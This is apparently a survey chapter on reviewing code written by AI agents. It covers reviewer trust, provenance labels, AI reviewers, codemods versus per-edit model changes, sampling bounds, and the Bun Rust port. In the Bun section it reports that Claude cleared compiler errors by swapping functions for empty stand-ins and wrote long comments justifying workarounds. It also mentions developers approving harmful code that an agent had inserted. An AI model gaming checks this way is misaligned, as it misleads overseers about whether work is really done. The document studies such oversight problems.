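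The same evidence, that most wrong programs give wrong answers rather than type errors, also supports using tests and dynamic languages. A test can catch the reversed transfer and the wrong discount, and if the tests also run every line that a type error would break, the checker adds little. Dynamic languages also let people put off decisions about types, which Lee and colleagues say often makes prototyping faster.

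How much a team gains from types depends largely on whether it has good tests. Voronkova and colleagues point out that tests are often missing or incomplete, and may be expensive or unsafe to run. A team gains less from types if people wrote thorough tests before the agent started than if the agent writes the tests afterwards. Most teams can use both tests and types, and the arguments above give little reason to choose only one.

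Comparisons between languages don't settle the question, because models have seen much more code in some languages than in others. Voronkova and colleagues gave five models the same kind of short tasks in several languages. The best model, Magicoder, solved 65.5% in Python, 48.9% in Java, 44.2% in Rust, 40.3% in Go and 34.6% in Lua. Python and Lua came first and last, though both are dynamic. The amount of training data is a likely reason, since Python is much more widely used than Lua. It can't be the only one, because all five models did better in Rust than in Go, even though Voronkova and colleagues class Rust as having less data.

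These scores also put typed languages at a disadvantage. Mündler and colleagues cite a test on difficult Rust problems in which 18% of the programs by OpenAI's o1-mini failed to compile, as did 27% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 39% of those by DeepSeek R1. In OCaml and Haskell, which also have strict types but appear less often in training data, 40% to 60% of each model's programs failed to compile. Each of these programs counted as a failure, but an agent that could run the compiler would have seen the errors and tried again. A Python program with a similar mistake might count as a success if no test reached the faulty code.

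TypeScript and JavaScript would be a fairer comparison, since they share most of their syntax and libraries. Researchers could give one agent the same tasks in both languages, let it run the tests in each and the type checker in TypeScript, and have people search the finished changes for remaining bugs. That would show whether types leave reviewers with fewer bugs to find, which pass rates can't show.

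## Reading code that a machine wrote

After the compiler and the tests have run, someone still has to read the change and decide whether it is right. An agent's change can differ from a colleague's in three ways that affect this review. The code may look polished even where its logic is weak, nobody may be able to explain why it was written that way, and the reviewer may trust or distrust AI in general. A provenance label, which tells the reviewer whether a person or an AI wrote the code, can change only the reviewer's trust, because it neither alters the code nor explains it.

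### Polish, missing reasons and trust

Agarwal and colleagues built a theory of how agents change code review from about 2,700 blog posts and forum threads. According to the theory, polished code makes reviewers read less closely, and scepticism makes them read more closely. When a change comes without a rationale, review is slower and less effective even for someone making a full effort, because the reviewer has to work out what the code is for before judging whether it works. These are hypotheses based on what practitioners write, and nobody has yet tested the theory as a whole.

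The argument about polish depends on habits that reviewers formed on human code. A colleague in a hurry tends to leave clumsy names and outdated comments as well as bugs, so reviewers learn to look harder at untidy code. A language model writes tidy names and full comments whether or not the logic is right. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people, mostly students, to check and repair code by GitHub's Copilot. Eleven of them praised its style and readability, but the code contained errors. In one program Copilot gave a lion feathers, and in another it hard-coded the answers to the examples instead of calculating them. AI-written code isn't always polished, though. In CodeRabbit's comparison, readability problems were more common in the AI-assisted pull requests.

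A reviewer may also be unable to find out why an agent made a change. Suppose a change makes the program retry a failed payment five times instead of three. A colleague who wrote it might explain that the bank's service often fails four times in a row. An agent can give an equally sensible answer, but unless the team has kept a record of the agent's work, the reviewer can't tell whether this was the original reason or one the agent made up when asked.

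### What a label changes

In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) tested how labelling a code revision as the work of a person or an AI affected 385 participants. Each participant reviewed a set of changes that included a proposed revision, which replaced some of the code in response to a reviewer's comment. GitHub lets people accept such a revision with a single action. The researchers varied the label and the complexity of the code. They also accounted for whether the revision was correct, so they could distinguish accepting an incorrect revision (over-compliance) from rejecting a correct one (under-compliance).

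The researchers expected people to rely more on shortcuts, such as the label, when the code was hard to follow. People accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex, a statistically significant effect. But the label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, and the effect of complexity did not clearly differ between the two labels.

Labels may still have an effect. If half the participants saw an incorrect revision, about 96 people judged one under each label. With groups that size, the 95% range for the difference in acceptance extends about 14 percentage points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect that a team would care about.

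Tang and colleagues had earlier found that telling people an AI wrote the code did help. They had Copilot write parts of three Java programs, choosing prompts that led it to produce 12 bugs. They told 14 participants that Copilot had written the code but didn't tell the other 14, 11 of whom didn't realise. Everyone had 20 minutes per program and could run the code and use Copilot.

The informed group made 97 of 168 possible repairs (57.7%), and the other group made 75 of 168 (44.6%). The informed participants also searched more, used Copilot more often and reported a higher mental workload. The difference in repairs is only just significant (p = 0.04), and the heavier use of Copilot may explain part of it. With so few participants, only a large difference could have reached significance, so the 13-point difference is probably an overestimate.

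Both results could be right. Tang's participants had time to investigate, so knowing about the AI could have prompted the extra checking that led to more repairs. Singh's participants had to accept or reject a suggestion, and someone who couldn't tell whether it was correct wouldn't find out from the label. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly concludes from Tang's experiment that disclosure made people search and verify more but did not itself verify the code.

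Tang and colleagues compared people who knew about the AI with people who mostly hadn't thought of it, while Singh and colleagues compared an AI label with a human one. By 2026 many reviewers may have suspected AI involvement regardless of the label. Singh's experiment deserves more weight on whether a label changes the decision to accept code, because it is larger and measured that decision directly.

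*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a third experiment, in which Huang and others gave 37 students pull requests labelled as the work of a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted those labelled as the machine's less often, but the effect was small, and the machine was an automated repair tool that predated today's language models.

These experiments can't show how much a missing explanation matters. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) points out that studies of review often use small changes from unfamiliar systems and leave out the interaction between author and reviewer. If participants can't question the author of the "human" code either, that code loses one of its main advantages over AI-generated code.

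Hora and Robbes found policies on AI in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories (cited in Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*). Of those policies, 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. The experiments suggest that disclosure helps reviewers catch bugs mainly if it leads them to check something they would otherwise skip.

### Stated distrust and rising approval

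*Plausible Is Not Enough*, by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Of the respondents, 64.9% said they initially trusted the AI-written ones less, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving them.

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Would block approval if still uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
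| Would count their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would pause the review if ownership was unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Respondents were also less willing to accept test coverage as sufficient evidence for AI-written changes. That caution makes sense if the agent wrote the tests too. But the survey relied on self-reports, and reviewers who intend to work through every critical case may not do so when they are tired.

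Reviewers appear less cautious in GitHub records. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests during a seven-month period in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. In the same repositories, the approval rate for human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient with everyone.

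This could be automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little checking. After many harmless changes, a reviewer may begin to approve from habit. But the agents also received updates during those months, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly. If the code improved, more approvals would be reasonable.

They favour habituation as the explanation because the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less (a correlation of −0.56). Better code would produce the same pattern, since a reviewer who finds fewer problems has less to comment on and more reason to approve. The median wait for a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which probably reflects longer queues rather than slower reading.

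Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the share for pull requests written by people. This is compatible with the earlier finding, despite the apparent conflict, because more changes can get a reviewer while experienced reviewers become quicker to approve. Neither set of records shows how many bad edits were merged. In a 2026 study at Northeastern University, most developers approved harmful code that an agent had inserted.

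### Duplicated code and polite reviewers

Suppose a project already has a function `slugify(title)` that turns a headline into a web address, and an agent writes `make_url_name(text)` to do the same job. Both work, but if somebody later fixes a bug in one, the other still has it. The diff shows only the new function, so the reviewer has to remember the old one or search for it.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, measured this kind of duplication in 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source Python project. They used a model that converts each function into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that functions that do similar things get similar vectors. The score for a pull request is

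score = the highest value of cos(new function, existing function)

taken over every pair of a new function and an existing one. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and a value of 1 means exactly the same direction. The researchers excluded functions that the author had only moved or renamed. The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people.

Because the score takes the highest value, pull requests that add more functions have more chances to score high. If each new function had a 10% chance of closely matching an existing one, a pull request with five new functions would have a 41% chance of containing at least one match. The gap may therefore partly reflect how many functions agents added, as well as how readily they repeated existing code.

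Huang, Chen and colleagues then used a program to classify the emotions in review comments from a wider set of 3,858 pull requests. Comments on agents' work were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while comments on people's work more often showed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. The researchers conclude that plausible-looking code hides duplication from reviewers.

That is possible, but their data don't connect the two findings. They measured duplication in one project and emotions across many, and didn't check whether reviewers had noticed the duplication. A reviewer can politely ask for a rewrite, and may see little point in getting angry at a machine. Reviewers could also miss duplicates in ugly code, because the diff doesn't show the existing function.

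### AI comments beside the diff

Many reviewers now see comments from an AI reviewer alongside the code. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* describes an experiment with 29 professionals that tested whether such comments help. According to a summary by Yang, He and colleagues (2026) in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, the comments redirected reviewers' attention and led them to find more low-severity issues, but reviewers didn't find more high-severity issues, save time or feel more confident.

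A likely reason is that each comment gives the reviewer a particular line to look at and a claim to check. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on five comments about naming and error messages has less time to check whether the code moves money in the right direction. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues found a similar problem among people checking whether published research could be reproduced. AI assistance brought no measurable advantage, and people who had it detected fewer major errors.

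AI reviewers have improved a great deal since the 2024 experiment with professionals. Yang and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,000 review tasks from open-source projects, each with one known bug. In half the tasks, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the merge, and in the other half, people found it after the merge. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, included the bug among its top five findings in 79.6% of the tasks where reviewers had caught it and 64.2% of the others.

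Agents missed more bugs in large changes, in changes that mixed several kinds of file, and in pull requests that were themselves bug fixes. When the bug was visible in the diff, the odds of detection were 2.6 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to 72%. Detection dropped by as much as 25.5% on 800 further tasks from two large company repositories. Only 22.8% of the bugs in those tasks were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Some agents also relied on misleading pull request descriptions or code comments.

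Human reviewers also find bugs harder to catch when the evidence is elsewhere in the program, so an AI's comments may help least where reviewers most need them. But humans were better at catching maintainability problems, while agents were better at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. These comparisons cover only bugs that somebody eventually found, so they don't include bugs that both humans and agents missed.

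Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. They count all the bugs that human reviewers had caught, plus the 64.2% of missed bugs that the agent found. They assume that people would find the same bugs after seeing the AI's comments, but the experiment with professionals suggests that the comments change where people look. Opus 5 also reported about six problems per review. The benchmark lists only one bug per task, so a reviewer would have to work out which of the other reported problems were real.

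Reviewers can keep the AI's comments from directing their attention by reading the change before opening them. This probably adds little time, since the comments didn't save time in the experiment.

### Ways to read an agent's change

Writing down the expected behaviour before reading the code can help a reviewer avoid accepting it just because it looks plausible. In the discount example from the Fregnan experiment, the reviewer would write that customers at levels 2, 3 and 4 get 10% off and those at levels 1 and 5 get nothing. Checking level 2 against `membershipLevel > 2` then exposes the bug, which about half the participants missed.

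The evidence for this practice is indirect. More than half the respondents in *Plausible Is Not Enough* said that reasoning through critical cases could be enough evidence to approve an AI-written change, but the survey didn't test whether people who do this find more bugs. The practice also depends on knowing what the change is supposed to do. A reviewer who takes the expected behaviour from the agent's description will repeat any misunderstanding in it, so the task the team gave the agent is a better source.

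Reading the tests first is another way to learn what the code should do. If an agent's test expects customers at level 2 to pay full price, the reviewer can spot the misunderstanding before looking at the code. The reviewer can also notice missing tests, such as when a file tests levels 1, 3 and 5 but neither end of the discount range. Respondents in the same survey said they prioritized inspecting tests more when an AI had written the change.

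Reading the tests first leaves the main code for later, when the reviewer's attention may have faded, as it did in the Fregnan experiment. Tests can also mislead a reviewer who treats them as the requirement. Reading them first makes most sense when they are short and the reviewer already knows the rule they test, or when a person wrote them before the agent started.

Reviewers can also ask for a reason for each edit that isn't mechanical. A rename repeated on 1,000 lines needs one reason, but a changed default or a new exception to a rule needs its own. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues report that practitioners were more willing to put effort into AI-written changes that came with a rationale grounded in the project, evidence of checking beyond the automated tests, and a person who would take responsibility after the merge. The paper calls the work left to reviewers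 when these are missing "reviewability debt".

Reviewers who are willing to review a change may still miss its bugs. Explanations may also make them less critical, which is one possible reason reviewers found so few defects in the annotated changes at Cisco. An agent can also give a convincing reason for a bad edit, so the most useful reasons are ones the reviewer can check. For example, if the agent justifies `discount = discount or 10` by saying that it behaves exactly like the old code, the reviewer can try a discount of 0 and see that it doesn't.

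## Checking a refactor too large to read in full

Suppose a refactor changes 3,000 calls to the `pause` function so that each passes a `Duration` instead of a number of seconds. At a minute per edit, a reviewer would need 50 hours to read them all. How much the reviewer can safely skip depends on whether a fixed rule or a language model produced the edits.

### One rule or 3,000 separate edits

A codemod is a program that applies the same edit throughout a codebase. Here its rule could be:

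```text
pause(X)  becomes  pause(Duration.seconds(X))
```

X stands for the call's original argument, which the codemod copies unchanged. It turns `pause(delay_ms / 1000)` into `pause(Duration.seconds(delay_ms / 1000))`, so it can't drop the division. The reviewer can check the rule and then look at a few results.

A faulty rule makes the same mistake wherever it applies, so finding one bad result can lead a reviewer to hundreds more. For example, a rule that looks only at the function's name also rewrites the calls that pause a video player. Rare forms of the call are easier to miss. A rule designed for the common form might turn `pause(seconds=30)` into `pause(Duration.seconds(seconds=30))`, which may not work. A reviewer therefore learns more from checking ten different forms than ten examples of the most common one.

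A language model that edits the files directly decides how to change each call separately. It may get 299 calls right and drop the division in the 300th, or improve a nearby line that it wasn't asked to change. Running the model again may not help the reviewer, because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out, the record of a successful run may not establish whether another run would produce the same result. A codemod produces the same result every time, so the reviewer can run it on the old code and compare the output with what the agent submitted to find any edits that the codemod didn't make.

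### How Google reviews changes across its codebase

Wright's *Large-Scale Changes*, a chapter of *Software Engineering at Google*, describes how Google updates hundreds of thousands of references, or millions in the largest cases, to an old function or name. Tools generate almost all of these edits. Google's rule of thumb is that an engineer with more than 500 edits to make will usually save time by learning the tools instead of editing by hand.

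The author sends a short proposal to a committee of about a dozen people. After the committee approves it, the author generates the edits, and a system called Rosie splits them into pieces along project boundaries. Rosie tests each piece separately, running every test that depends on the changed files, and sends the piece to a reviewer.

Google found that when the owners of each part of the code reviewed these changes, they trusted the engineers behind them too much and often gave the pieces only a cursory look. It now sends owners a piece only when the review needs their knowledge of the code. The other pieces go to a "global approver", one person who may approve changes anywhere and who knows what this change should look like and how it could fail. The approver uses tools that compare each piece with the expected pattern and approve those that match. The approver then reads by hand only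 the small number that don't match because an edit conflicted with somebody else's work or a tool malfunctioned.

Wright doesn't say how many bad edits got through, so the chapter is evidence that the method is practical at Google's scale, but it doesn't show how often the method catches bad edits. The method also relies on how Google makes the edits. Google trusts them enough to ignore failures in tests that have recently been unreliable, and Wright reports that this rarely lets a bug through. A team whose model edits each place separately has much less reason to ignore a failing test.

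Even a simple rule can be unsafe. The committee once rejected a proposal to replace every `NULL` in the company's code with `nullptr`, a newer way to write an empty pointer in C++, because it considered the change dangerous. Wright doesn't explain the danger, but one likely problem is that some code treats `NULL` as the number zero.

### Asking the agent for the codemod

If a team asks the agent to write a codemod instead of making the edits itself, the team gets a rule it can check. For example, the agent might write a 40-line program that rewrites 2,940 of the 3,000 calls and lists the other 60 as forms it doesn't handle. The reviewer reads the 40 lines, runs the program on the old code to confirm that it produces the submitted change, and looks at one result for each form of the call. The agent edits the remaining 60 calls in a separate commit, and the reviewer reads all of those edits.

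Using a codemod would not have been worthwhile for many teams when an engineer had to spend days learning the tools. Now that an agent can write one in a few minutes, it is probably worthwhile well below Google's 500 edits. The reviewer should still be suspicious of a long codemod, because one that contains special instructions for 200 named files is in effect 200 separate edits.

Some refactors can't be described by a single rule. To split a 2,000-line class into four, somebody has to decide where each function belongs. But the agent can write those decisions down as a list of functions and destinations, and a codemod can then move the functions. The reviewer can check the decisions by reading the list, which takes a few minutes, instead of looking for altered characters in 2,000 moved lines.

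### Evidence about edits made one at a time

When a model has already edited thousands of places directly, the reviewer can ask for evidence other than the diff, but each kind of evidence misses different mistakes.

#### Tests that the refactor didn't change

If the tests that existed before the refactor pass on both the old and new code, and the agent hasn't edited them, the new code behaves the same in every case they cover. The reviewer can check for edits in seconds, because the diff of the test folder should be empty. Some tests do have to change, for example when they call a function by its old name, and those edits belong in a separate commit that somebody reads in full.

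But if no test sets a customer's discount to 0, the faulty `discount = discount or 10` passes them all.

#### Running the old and new code on the same inputs

A refactor has an unusual advantage, which is that the old program already gives the right answers. The reviewer doesn't need to know what the price should be, only whether the two versions agree:

```python
for discount in [None, 0, 5, 25]:
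    assert new_price(discount) == old_price(discount), discount
```

This stops at 0, the one value on which the versions differ.

Teams often use recorded inputs from real customers, which are realistic but may leave out rare cases. If one order in 10,000 has a discount of exactly 0, a run on 1,000 recorded orders has only about a 10% chance of including one. Adding unusual values, such as zero, empty text and a missing record, takes almost no effort.

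Comparing return values also misses side effects. A function that now sends the receipt twice still returns the same order, so the comparison has to record emails, payments and database changes, using stand-ins for the real services. It can also raise false alarms, which somebody has to filter out, because anything that depends on the time or on random numbers can differ between two runs of identical code.

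#### Diffs that hide moves and renames

Some tools detect blocks of code that have only moved and mark or collapse them. For a rename, a script can change the new name back to the old one and compare the files again. If no difference remains, the agent changed only the name, but the script doesn't check whether the old name also appears in a database or a settings file.

Hiding moved lines is riskier, because order matters. Suppose this code works out the delivery charge:

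```python
total = total * 1.2      # add tax
if total > 100:
    delivery = 0
```

A customer who spends 90 owes 108 with tax and gets free delivery. If the agent moves the tax line below the other two, the same customer pays for delivery, even though the text of each line is unchanged. Folding away whole functions that moved is safer than folding away lines that moved within a function, but even a whole function can behave differently in a new file if a name it uses refers to something else there.

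#### A list of the exceptions

The reviewer can also borrow the global approver's method and have a script list every edit that doesn't fit the stated pattern. The script has to compare each old line with the new one, because a check of the new line alone would accept `pause(Duration.seconds(delay_ms))`, which has the right form but is missing the division that converts milliseconds to seconds. A separate script should make the list, because the agent's own list would omit any mistakes it failed to detect.

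The list can't show edits that fit the pattern but shouldn't have been made, or places the agent should have edited but didn't. A type checker finds many of the missed places, as it did with the callers of `pause`.

### What a clean sample shows

The reviewer can also read some of the edits and judge the rest by them. Suppose a share p of the edits is bad and the reviewer picks n at random. The chance that all n are good is about

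(1 − p)ⁿ

A cautious reviewer wants the largest p that could still plausibly produce a clean sample. Setting the chance of a clean sample to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n unless n is small. For a clean sample of 100 edits, the bound is about 3%, or about 90 of the 3,000 edits. If more than that were bad, a sample of 100 would usually have included at least one bad edit.

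The reviewer has to read nearly 800 edits to lower the bound from 90 bad edits to 10, and 2,850, or 95% of the change, to rule out even one with the same confidence. Sampling can therefore show that a refactor isn't full of mistakes, but it is unlikely to catch a single edit that sends money to the wrong account, so the reviewer should read all of the payment code.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad edit in the sample. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, people found about half of the planted bugs. If a reviewer notices a bad edit with probability d, the bound becomes 3/(n × d), so a detection rate of 50% doubles it to 6%, or about 180 edits. If a second reviewer reads the same 100 edits and also finds half of the bad ones, independently of the first, the combined rate rises to 75% and the bound falls to about 120 edits. A second reviewer adds nothing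 if both overlook the same kind of mistake, and a larger sample doesn't help with mistakes that neither can recognise.

Errors also tend to cluster, because a model that misunderstands a file may get every edit in it wrong. Clustering doesn't affect the bound when the reviewer picks edits at random from the whole change, but few people do that, since it is more natural to open a file and read all of it. Suppose the 3,000 edits are spread over 150 files, 20 in each, and each file is either entirely right or entirely wrong. A reviewer who reads five files has read 100 edits but made only five independent observations.

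| What the reviewer read without finding a problem | How many of the 3,000 edits could still be bad |
|---|---|
| 100 random edits, recognising every bad one | About 90 |
| 100 random edits, recognising half of the bad ones | About 180 |
| All the edits in 5 random files, if errors spoil whole files | 1,320 |
| One edit in each of 100 random files, if errors spoil whole files | 40 |

The last two rows take the same amount of reading. When errors spoil whole files, one edit is enough to judge a file, so a sample spread over many files is far more informative. But the reviewer has to work out what each file is for, so in practice this would take longer than reading five files.

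When a reviewer finds a bad edit made by a codemod, the team corrects the rule and runs it again, which repairs every edit with the same fault. If a model made the edits one at a time, correcting a bad edit repairs only that one. Finding one bad edit in a sample of 100 leaves an upper bound of about 140 bad edits in 3,000. The next step is to work out what went wrong and search for other places where it could have happened.

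### The Bun port

Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript software, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Until May 2026, most of it was written in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun into Rust. A port like this poses the same problem for reviewers as a refactor. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has a stake in the result.

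The old code had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. Over 11 days, Sumner ran about 50 workflows, each a loop in which some copies of Claude wrote code and others reviewed it. At the peak, about 64 copies were working, and he was the only engineer supervising them. The resulting change added 1,009,272 lines.

At Smart Bear's recommended 400 lines an hour, reading all of it would take about 2,500 hours. Eleven days is 264 hours, so even without sleeping, Sumner could have read only about a tenth of the new code. He says he read the instructions for the translation, monitored what the workflows produced, checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies, and read "a lot of the code" alongside the original. He doesn't say how many lines he read or how he chose them, so the sampling bound can't be applied.

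#### Instructions in place of a rule

A simple codemod couldn't have done the translation, because Rust requires decisions about memory that aren't written in the Zig code. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in the old code should look in Rust. Claude wrote this up as a porting guide, then analysed every field of every data structure to determine how long its memory had to last. Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

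Gergely says in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the guide had about 600 lines. One rule required Claude to add a comment wherever it had to rearrange the code to satisfy Rust's compiler, so that people comparing the two versions later wouldn't be confused. These comments serve as a list of the rearrangements within the code itself, but they include only those that Claude recognised.

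A guide in ordinary language is weaker than a codemod, because each copy of Claude can interpret it differently. Sumner tried to compensate by assigning at least two AI reviewers to each copy that wrote code. The reviewers did not see the author's reasoning and were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, they found code that compiled but freed memory that a library was still using and would later free again. When Sumner saw a recurring fault, he changed the instructions and had the workflow redo the work, much as one would correct a codemod.

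#### What the compiler and the tests did

None of the code worked when the translation was finished. After the workflows untangled circular dependencies between parts of the program, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which Sumner used as a list of tasks. At one point Claude began clearing errors by replacing the functions that caused them with empty stand-ins. It also wrote long comments to justify its workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

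The compiler could check types and much of the memory handling, but the tests had to check whether the new program behaved like the old one. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Debian Linux, one of the systems used, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million individual checks. In the first full run, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 did. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and that he confirmed they were running. He merged the change on 14 May, once the tests passed on all six platforms.

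#### Unsafe code

Rust lets programmers mark a block of code as `unsafe`, which permits operations that the compiler can't check, such as following a raw memory address. Bun needs some of these operations to work with libraries in C and C++. In July, about 27,000 of its 780,000 lines of Rust (3.5%) were in unsafe blocks. Most of the blocks are a single line, and Sumner expects the share to fall as the team rewrites the code in a style more typical of Rust.

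These blocks are an obvious place for a reviewer to start, but a mistake in one can affect code outside it. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), a summary from two days after the merge, describes a report of a function that could leave other code with a reference to memory that was no longer valid. Callers didn't need an `unsafe` mark to use the function, so a reviewer who read only marked callers would have missed the danger. The proposed fix was to add the mark. The changelog *2026 W20* (2026) reports that in the same week the team began checking selected parts with Miri, a tool that runs Rust code and looks for violations of this sort. The team also fixed a serious violation in a basic data structure that week.

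#### Nineteen known regressions

By 8 July the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the Zig version and no longer did. Sumner writes that most came from code that looks the same in both languages but does something different. This pair, in shortened form, is one of them:

```text
Zig:   assert(insertStale(file) == index)
Rust:  debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == index)
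```

The Zig line and its Rust translation both add a file to a list and check its position. Zig always adds the file. Rust removes the whole `debug_assert!` line from release builds, the versions that users get, so those builds never added the file, and automatic reloading of edited pages broke for some projects. The translation would look faithful to a reviewer comparing the two versions side by side, but someone who knows this difference can search the entire codebase for other `debug_assert!` lines that do more than check something.

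Another regression was visible in the text of the new code. Claude had set the size of a block of memory to 64, with a comment marking the value as a stand-in until a later phase. The original size was usually 2,048. The stand-in was left in place, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded that limit. A search for words like "stand-in", "placeholder" and "for now" takes a few seconds and would probably have found it.

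The nineteen regressions are only those that people noticed in the eight weeks after the merge, before the stable release. Nineteen would be remarkably few for a million lines if there were no others. Many people were already using the Rust version by then, because Claude Code had included it since June. Willison (2026) confirmed this in July by finding the names of 563 Rust files in the copy of Claude Code on his computer.

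#### Whether the tests were enough

Kelley (2026) raises the most important objection in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*. Kelley created Zig and has a long-standing quarrel with Sumner, but his argument doesn't depend on that quarrel. Sumner gave Bun's many memory bugs as his reason for leaving Zig, and Bun's tests had failed to catch those bugs. Kelley asks why anyone should trust the same tests to catch the bugs in a million lines of "unreviewed slop".

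Part of the answer is that the port was easier to test. The tests only had to show that the new program behaved like the old one, and an old bug that survived the translation wasn't a failure of the port. Rust's compiler also rejects many of the memory mistakes that the tests had missed in Zig. AI reviewers had read every line of the code, and Sumner had read some of it.

But Kelley is right that the same gaps in the tests affected both versions. Where the tests had missed an old bug, they would probably miss a new one too, leaving only the compiler or a reviewer to catch it. The 19 regressions got past the tests, the compiler and the reviewers. The team seems to have accepted that the tests weren't sufficient, because after the merge it ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began feeding generated inputs to Bun's parsers around the clock. Those inputs had led to about 15 proposed fixes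 by July.

Comparing the two versions directly showed improvements. Prisma, a company that launched a product on the new version, describes a script that exposed a memory leak. Memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 repetitions on the last Zig version, but peaked at about 118 megabytes over 4,096 repetitions on the Rust version. This is good evidence that the port fixed that leak, but a script written to reproduce an old bug isn't designed to find new ones.

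Gergely thinks other teams can repeat the method if they have an engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely good set of tests, and enough money. The port would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. The tests are probably the hardest to obtain, since few programs have a million checks that work regardless of the language the program is written in. A team without such tests would have to write them against the old code before the agent starts.

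One port also can't show how often agents' refactors change behaviour. The number of refactors that teams merge wouldn't show it either, because a team can merge one without noticing that it changed behaviour. Researchers would have to run the code from before and after many refactors on the same inputs and count how often the results differ.

Sumner treated merging and releasing as separate decisions. In May he was confident enough to commit the team to the Rust code, but not to release it to everyone. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the stable release 14 weeks later, on 20 August. In the meantime, users who tried the preview could report problems, and the team could still send everyone else to the last Zig version.

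## Sharing out review when agents submit more than people can read

Few teams have Bun's million checks, or three months between merging a change and releasing it. Most get a steady stream of ordinary changes. When agents submit more than people can read, the team has to decide which changes a person should review.

### A company that doubled its output

The best-documented case is the company that He and colleagues followed, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target for each engineer to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged per month within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

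The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company also had more developers by then, so total pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times.

The changes got longer too. The median rose from 35 to 61 lines, which is still short, but the share of changes with at least 500 lines rose from 10% to 14%. The average developer changed 2.4 times as many lines a month as before. Since the numbers of authors and reviewers grew at about the same rate, the amount of code per reviewer must also have more than doubled.

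The table applies the published review rates to this growth to estimate where the extra changes went, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025. The figures are approximate because the percentages may not all be measured from the same month.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it silently | 50 | 146 |
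| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People therefore did more reviewing, even though they reviewed a smaller share of the changes. They commented on about two thirds more pull requests, but there were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each commented on about as many as before. This matches the company's records, in which the median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. Most of the additional pull requests were either approved silently or not reviewed by a person.

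AI reviewers did much of the extra reviewing. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, and late in the period the company began to approve some changes automatically.

Merging got faster overall because fewer changes waited for a reviewer's comments, which made the delays in human review look smaller than they were. At the worst point in 2025, one change in ten took longer than about 66 hours from first commit to merge, and this figure fell in early 2026. For changes that drew a human comment, the same figure was about 63 hours before the surge, 114 at the peak and still about 73 in 2026.

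### What a flat revert rate can show

Neither reverts nor follow-up bug fixes indicated a drop in quality, but that is not enough to conclude that the company didn't need the missing reviews.

The test of follow-up fixes is too imprecise for that. He and colleagues checked whether the developer who submitted a change opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week. Developers did so after 45.5% of changes, presumably often for unrelated reasons, and the data didn't show which files each change touched. After AI-written changes, developers were about five percentage points more likely to open a fix, but also about five points more likely to open a new feature, and the two effects differed by only 0.3 points. The published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about two points on either side of that difference. If one AI-written change in 30 had contained an extra bug that its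 developer fixed within the week, the result would still have fallen inside that interval.

Growth also lowers the measured revert rate, which makes a growing company look safer than it is. Suppose the team reverts 2% of all changes, always three months after merging them, and the number of changes grows by 10% a month. Dividing this month's reverts by this month's changes then gives 1.5%. Most reverts probably happen sooner, so the real distortion is smaller.

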